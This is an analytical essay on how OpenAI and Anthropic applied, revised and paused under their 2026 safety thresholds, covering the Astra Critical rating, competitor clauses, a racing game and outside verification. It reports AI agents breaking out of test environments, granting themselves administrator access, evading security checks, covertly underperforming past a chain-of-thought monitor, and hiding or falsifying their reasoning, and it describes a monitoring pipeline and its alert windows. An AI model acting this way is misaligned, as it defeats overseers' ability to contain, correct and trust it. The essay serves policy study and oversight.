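Nobody had been monitoring the research model. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not give that reason. It says that monitoring had focused on internal use and on the largest training runs, which the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The two accounts are consistent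 if staff chose what to monitor by how capable they thought each model was. Such a policy would be circular, because monitoring is one way a company finds out that it has underestimated a model.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If this is right, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own tests. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

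The incident also gave new weight to the dispute over whether a model rated High in cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating. The incident does not settle what the sentence means, because a test is arguably not "deployment", but the safeguards are meant for this danger, a model exceeding its instructions inside the company.

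### "Cannot rule out"

On 6 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The company added that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, but Axios reported that another model from the same family had created administrator access for itself in a separate test.

OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It isolated test systems, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the weights and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first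 time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by being rewarded for successful work. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

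The two-week pause seems to have had more to do with the break-in than with Astra's test results. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI places the pause after the Hugging Face incident, and its purpose was to secure the systems in which models train. In early August, OpenAI staff were already telling a security conference that they were "consciously slowing down research". The threshold therefore does not explain the whole slowdown. It did lead OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of the new controls and to monitor Astra more closely. It probably also caused some of the delay to the larger runs, for which OpenAI gives no separate cause.

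The new monitoring is the most expensive measure for which OpenAI has published a cost. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot. This applies the cautious rule of proof to a single training run, but a model could still continue for about an hour after the system first detects a concern.

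OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it spends on running the monitored models. A run that would have cost $10 million costs about $12 million. The estimate excludes the computing used to update a model's weights, so monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the company's total computing bill.

### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The strongest evidence came from its own experts, who gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. An attack on the core of a hardened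 operating system took no more than 12 hours.

The outside evidence was weaker. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results and argued that two successes in its own laboratory were too few for a Critical rating, but it chose the stricter rating.

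Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get its full power. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw with ordinary access, compared with 92 percent with the access given to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

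These limits do little if users can talk the model out of them. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and the full system adds further filters. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's automated searches did find new ones, which the company then addressed.

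The evidence is less reassuring about the other danger, that Astra might cause harm without being asked to. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra underperformed covertly only when explicitly told to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long and complicated reasoning. Still, the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

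That admission affects the threshold decision as well as the safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra was below High in AI research, partly because it scored 78 percent on a test of fixing faults in real experiments, below the alarm level. A low score supports that finding only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed, but it is less able to detect this than it was with the previous model.

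### What the framework required

| Step | Basis in the framework | Confirmation from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | None specific. OpenAI improvised it after the incident | OpenAI names nobody |
| Announcement of 7 August | Voluntary. The framework promises disclosure at major releases | A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration of the delay |
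| Pause in Astra work that lacked the new controls | Required in substance, since a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development | OpenAI names nobody |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use | The framework suggests monitoring as one option. The design was new | The British AI Security Institute tested abilities that could help Astra evade it, but not the system itself |
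| Critical rating | Required assessment | Irregular ran separate tests, and the makers of the affected software received reports of the flaws |
| Restricted cyber functions | Required to the extent needed to reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI chose the method | Customers can see what the model refuses, and outside firms tried to bypass the limits |

Outsiders could check the finished product much better than the conduct that led up to it. Anyone with an account can test whether Astra refuses to write an attack, but only OpenAI's records show whether a training run was paused for two weeks. The AI Security Institute, an outside tester, had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring works overall. OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and operating system, with good reason, since they might still be vulnerable,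 but this means readers cannot check with their makers.

The rule that looked strictest, the halt to development for a Critical model, had the least effect. It lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the framework never set out such a standard. Its detailed lists of safeguards and security controls are for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model needs while preparing one for release.

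By the time of the formal rating, OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and leadership found the safeguards sufficient for release. If the order to halt takes effect only with a formal rating, it may never have applied. The public has a summary of the internal report on safeguards, but no standard written beforehand to compare it with. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had predicted this difficulty in 2025, objecting that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

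### Did the threshold work?

People who think it did can point out that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, moved its research onto more secure systems, paid for much more monitoring and withheld some of the model's most marketable abilities from most customers. It also announced a problem with an unreleased product when it could have kept quiet. Under the framework, OpenAI committed to putting sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a Critical model, not to keeping it off the market, so the release does not by itself break the commitment.

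The opposite reading is based on the timing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, presents OpenAI as going ahead with the release anyway, a month after the model had triggered the company's safety procedures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asks whether the alarm came too late, since OpenAI's agents had already escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks. OpenAI was also rewriting the rules while it applied them, and the same leadership controlled both.

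The speed of the release is the weaker of these objections. OpenAI had been building cyber safeguards since February, and four weeks may be enough to strengthen existing protections. The missing standard is more serious, because without one nobody can say what result would have kept Astra from being released. If an executive's confidence is enough to meet the threshold, the threshold gives little protection against overconfidence. The Hugging Face incident happened because the company had been overconfident about a different model.

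Astra shows that a threshold can change what a company does, even when the change is expensive. But the slowdown was also partly a reaction to an embarrassing break-in, and the two influences can't be fully separated. A better test would be a model that crossed a threshold when there had been no recent incident, and whose safeguards were not ready and could not be made ready soon.

Something closer to that may have happened a few weeks later. News outlets reported in late September that OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because its researchers had safety concerns. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of 15 outlets' coverage, found that they agreed on the facts. Giving up a planned product is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying one. It is less clear that a published threshold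 influenced the decision, and a company that cancels a model at its own discretion is equally free to release the next one. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to public release.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic had acted on a "cannot rule out" finding more than a year before Astra. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help.

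The protections had two parts. Automated filters screened conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security made it harder to steal the model's weights, for instance by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. It released the model on the day it announced the decision, so customers saw no pause.

The difference from Astra lies largely in preparation. Anthropic had published a description of ASL-3 well before it needed the standard, and its staff had been working towards it. When the evidence became unclear, the company could apply a standard that already existed. This made caution relatively easy, and companies are more likely to be cautious when it is easy. Anthropic still judged for itself whether it had met its own standard, but others could at least compare its actions with the published description.

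The second decision concerned AI research. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, since expected acceleration counts as well as observed.

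A threshold based on what a company expects is crossed even earlier than one based on what it cannot rule out. With Opus 4, Anthropic was uncertain about a model it had already built, while its November finding was about models still to come. Erring early is right for a danger that could grow quickly once it began, because safeguards that start after the danger accelerates may never catch up.

A less flattering interpretation is that relying on an expectation, which outsiders have difficulty checking, let Anthropic avoid saying that its existing models had crossed the line. METR came closer to saying so in its review of the July models and in its estimate, published five days before the filing, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate does not prove Anthropic wrong, because it covers only well-specified tasks and because AI tools that only make up for a slowdown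 do not count towards the threshold.

The finding had modest consequences. Anthropic's plans for this threshold consist mainly of security work and disclosure, some of which was already under way. The policy does not require the company to halt training, internal use or release, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same month.

Anthropic thus used a more cautious rule of proof in 2026 than in 2025, but attached a weaker response to it. The two changes are probably related. By the reasoning in p > C/H, a company can declare a threshold crossed on slight evidence when the declaration commits it to little. The same declaration would have committed Anthropic to far more under its earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February, as Axios noted in its report on Astra.

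## Why companies revise limits when keeping them becomes costly

When Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if necessary, keeping the promise required almost no sacrifice. Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic later recalled, and none was near a level at which the company would have had to stop. When it withdrew the promise in February 2026, its quick biology tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk from a new model was low. Nine months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). People can make such a promise sincerely and still break it, because they don't have to give anything up to keep it until years later.

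### A game with two companies

Game theorists model this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two AI companies each decide whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to race ahead. The payoff numbers stand for whatever the companies value, such as profit or influence over the technology.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
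| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A gets one more by racing either way, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or dishonest. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

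A penalty does change the numbers. Suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability q, and the company then loses F. Racing now yields on average 4 − qF against a rival that holds back and 1 − qF against a rival that races. Holding back is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − qF, and in the second if 0 > 1 − qF. Both conditions reduce to

q × F > 1.

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10, which is two and a half times what a lone racer gains. For a company that writes, checks and enforces its own limit, the expected penalty, q × F, is close to zero, apart from the damage to its reputation if someone finds out.

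The game leaves out reputation, which can matter a great deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example from recruiting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". If better recruits and more trusting customers are worth more than 1 to a company that holds back, it will hold back even without an inspector.

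Most of the evidence that reputation is worth that much comes from measures that cost companies little. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of its own. Some companies also copied its biological weapons filters, which Anthropic could run at reasonable cost. Amodei gives no example of a rival that gave up a profitable model to attract recruits. He also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

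The companies also meet more than once. Suppose there is a probability d that each round leads to another, and that each company holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Holding back throughout is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d). Racing now is worth 4 in this round and 1 in each later one, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, so d ≥ 1/3.

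This condition is easy to meet, which is why competitors in many industries keep informal agreements for years. But each company has to be able to see whether the other has raced, which is hard when companies train their models in private. Each company must also expect the contest to continue. If its executives believe that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead permanently, they will treat the current round as the last, and d will fall towards zero.

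*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field.

The result also depends on how bad a race would be. If two racing companies might cause a catastrophe that would ruin them too, each company's payoff when both race could be −1 instead of 1. A company that expected its rival to race no matter what would then do better to hold back and get 0. It would still be tempted to race if the other held back, but racing would no longer be best in every case. Some of the disagreement about whether a careful company should ever stop alone comes from different estimates of this payoff.

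### What Anthropic promised and what it removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out the safeguards in numbered levels, including levels for models Anthropic had not yet built. If a model was about to reach a level for which it lacked adequate safeguards, the company would have to pause development and release.

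The promise always had an exception, as GovAI shows from the policy's footnotes. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation. In that situation, the company could have gone ahead without the required safeguards and still complied with its policy.

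Version 3.0 no longer contains the promise to pause. Anthropic also dropped the numbered levels for future models. It no longer commits itself to security that could keep a state from stealing its weights, and instead recommends that standard to the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would publish an argument that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons.

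In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report must also cover unreleased models that could pose significant additional risks. In the original text of version 3.0, Anthropic included in this group any model that does large-scale research without supervision. Under the April revision, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

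The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls them "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress publicly. One goal was to automate the search for ways around its filters and do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This suggests that a published date can help a team finish a project, as Anthropic had hoped. But the company had chosen a goal it expected to reach, and reaching it didn't require giving up a product.

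### Clauses that depend on competitors

A competitor clause lets a company adjust its safeguards in response to what its rivals do. The three leading companies have written such clauses very differently. OpenAI's clause is in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is in its February 2025 framework.

| | What a rival has to do | How the company may respond | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
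| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Make the case for US regulation |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Adopt safeguards that are more effective | Make a significant effort to match them | Strong evidence, and comparable cost |
| OpenAI | Build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
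| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own | No comparable list |

Google DeepMind reasons that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer has them. Securing model weights is one example, because a thief only needs to find one poorly guarded company. But Google DeepMind can act on this reasoning at any time without announcing it. OpenAI has to announce such a change, which gives critics a date and a claim to examine. However, OpenAI's clause sets a low minimum. If the least careful rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than that rival, although it would also have to argue that this adds no meaningful risk.

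As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Under its current clause, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic led by two months, it could delay a dangerous model for about that long before a rival caught up, but the clause would require no delay if it had no lead.

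This change matters because companies know little about each other's safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may lower its protections, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic follows its stricter industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so uncertainty leaves its safeguards weaker. Better information about rivals would therefore strengthen Anthropic's commitment but could weaken OpenAI's.

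### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic gives three reasons for the revision. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure itself. Second, governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites RAND, which judged the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

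The third reason, the difficulty of building adequate safeguards, cannot by itself justify withdrawing the promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the case in which Anthropic could not build them. Anthropic needs a further argument, and in the policy it argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

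GovAI argues that Anthropic had a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it into very expensive measures or a pause, and that a weaker required response lets the company be more honest about what its models can do. Its November declaration about AI-accelerated progress may be an example, since it came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative about Anthropic's revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer this last option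 to a commitment that nobody would have followed, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to really pause.

They also see a drawback to the revision. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have pushed governments to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. If the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to do the same. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found weakened pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well, though the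 timing alone does not show that Anthropic's example was the cause.

Other critics regard the revision as a breach of trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on those promises. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, defended policies of this kind in an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the promises can't undo that decision now.

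The exception in the footnotes is a partial defence, since a careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. The company gained recruits and goodwill from that impression, then defended the revision with an argument that fits a conditional commitment. Even people who accept the argument have reason to expect less from the company's next promise.

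### Would a pause by one company lower the risk?

Anthropic's main argument rests on the claim that a pause by one developer could leave the world no safer, or even less safe. A calculation with invented figures shows when this would be true. Suppose a careful company has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, its rival has a 3 percent chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

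1 − 0.995 × 0.97, or about 3.5 percent.

If the careful company pauses, only the rival's 3 percent risk remains. But the pause makes things worse if it raises that risk by more than half a percentage point. This is quite possible, for example because the rival could gain customers and researchers and feel less pressure to match anyone's safeguards.

But the old promise applied to a different case, in which Anthropic could not keep the risk from its own model acceptable. If that model carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9 percent. A pause would lower it to 3 percent if the rival's risk stayed the same, and would still reduce it unless the rival became more than about two and a half times as dangerous. The argument against pausing alone therefore weakens as a company's own model becomes more dangerous, and is strongest for companies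 with safe models, which have no need to pause.

Anthropic can reply that one year is too short a period. A company that falls behind may lose its influence on later, more dangerous models and the chance to study them. This is a good argument against stopping for years, but a weaker one against pausing for a few months, because the company would keep its staff and could go on studying the models it already has.

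A commenter called RogerDearnaley makes a related case under the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if Anthropic believes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it leads and only 60 percent when someone else does. The reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If OpenAI's executives believe the same about OpenAI, both companies race, each convinced that it is lowering the risk.

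The events of 2026 offer a little evidence that one company can pause briefly without losing its influence or making its rivals abandon caution. OpenAI slowed its research in August during the Astra affair. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent had escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic kept releasing new models during those months, but OpenAI remained one of the leading developers, and in November Anthropic put off its own next training run.

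### What employees fear about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

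Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that the companies would put profits ahead of safety.

These anonymous accounts can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree, and alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the accounts in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even when this was costly.

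Anthropic's point matters for how companies word their limits, because many of the strictest requirements in the frameworks apply when a company releases a model. A company that never released a model would avoid them, and could still use it to write software and speed up research. Outsiders would know less about such a model than about a public one, and customers and independent researchers could not find its faults. Employees would be almost the only people able to object, so any limit on internal use would depend partly on their willingness to speak up. Employees are also among the factors the game leaves out, and they matter there because a company that loses its researchers gains little from racing.

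### The announcements of 30 November

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks very substantial in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

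Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It introduced a waiting period too, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposed in the same essay, which would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

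The waiting period is meant to keep each new model from immediately starting to improve the next. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, expects even two weeks to help, since people get some time to study a model before it contributes to its successor. Much depends on how Anthropic applies the wording, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. A tool that its staff build for safety work may also speed up other work.

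In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the two measures. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can start from better methods. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model delays progress more than a longer one-time wait.

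The six-week delay could still be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect and align one particular model better. But given these figures, the delay doesn't give the rest of the world six more weeks to prepare.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, say there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which may loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also say a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. They propose perplexity as a shared measure, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models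 do.

The principles resemble the if-then commitments that both companies have had since 2023, except that they would apply to every leading developer. OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic does, that without shared rules the cautious companies would fall behind. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In terms of the game, they specify neither q nor F. Downes (2026), who writes about technology and education, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the first principle until someone attaches a number to it, but it is too harsh on the second, which would at least put the burden of proof on the developer.

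### Does a voluntary delay show that a limit binds?

The strongest doubt about Anthropic's delay came from Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell. A second commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That safeguard is plausible after the Axios report, though it works better against an outright lie than against a real delay that happens to be convenient.

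The cost is also hard to judge. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent to $106.45. Investors may have liked something else in the news, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down. If investors and customers reward a delay, it is a welcome example of the Race to the Top, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if holding back meant losing them.

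No published limit required the delay. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for AI research had been crossed, but its plans for that threshold did not include postponing any training. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models. In the passage announcing this, he gave no measure that outsiders could use to tell whether Anthropic had met the standard. The people who set the standard will also decide whether the company has met it, and the company benefits from resuming.

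Supporters of flexible commitments can still take some encouragement from Anthropic's decision to delay a major training run without being forced to, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. GovAI researchers had doubted that the company would pause even while the promise was in place. Under the old policy, such a delay might have looked like an admission that the company's safeguards had failed, giving it a reason to avoid one. Executives who are free to choose can act early, on a suspicion, and for reasons that no one wrote into a rule.

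They are equally free to stop. A limit binds only if it holds when the people in charge would prefer to go ahead. In November they preferred to wait, so that decision did not show whether the limit binds. The January decision will be more informative, especially if a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's security work is unfinished.

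## How outsiders check a company's claims

Anthropic says it has put off its next pretraining run from November to January. The best evidence would be a record of how its chips were used in November, which Anthropic holds. Companies also hold the best evidence for many of the claims that determine whether they have kept a limit, so how much outsiders can confirm depends on how much the companies let them see.

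### Six levels of access

| Access | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the company promised, and whether its reasoning holds together | Whether the facts are right and complete |
| Use of the public model | How the released version behaves and what it refuses | Its abilities without filters, and everything about unreleased models |
| Early access | The same, while a warning can still affect the release | Whether the final version is the same |
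| Access without safeguards | Something closer to the model's full ability | How the company protects the model and uses it internally |
| Internal data and interviews | The pace of progress, and how internal models score | Whether the company held back records that matter |
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Faults that nobody at the company has noticed, and changes after the evaluators leave |

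Anyone can read the documents a company publishes, but they reveal only the faults the company knows about. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Before Anthropic noticed the gap, nobody could have learned of it from anything the company published.

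METR had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Part of METR's conclusion therefore relied on statements from the company it was assessing. Testers learn more about what a determined attacker could do when they get a version without safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5 in July. But testing a model can't show whether the company protects its weights well.

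Customers cannot test a model that only a company's own staff use. Anthropic's August report covers one, called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Leaving such models out of an analysis can hide a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single recent jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The scores of internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

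Evaluators who work inside a company can compare what it does with what it has written. METR (2026) had a researcher work inside Anthropic for weeks to test the software that monitors its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

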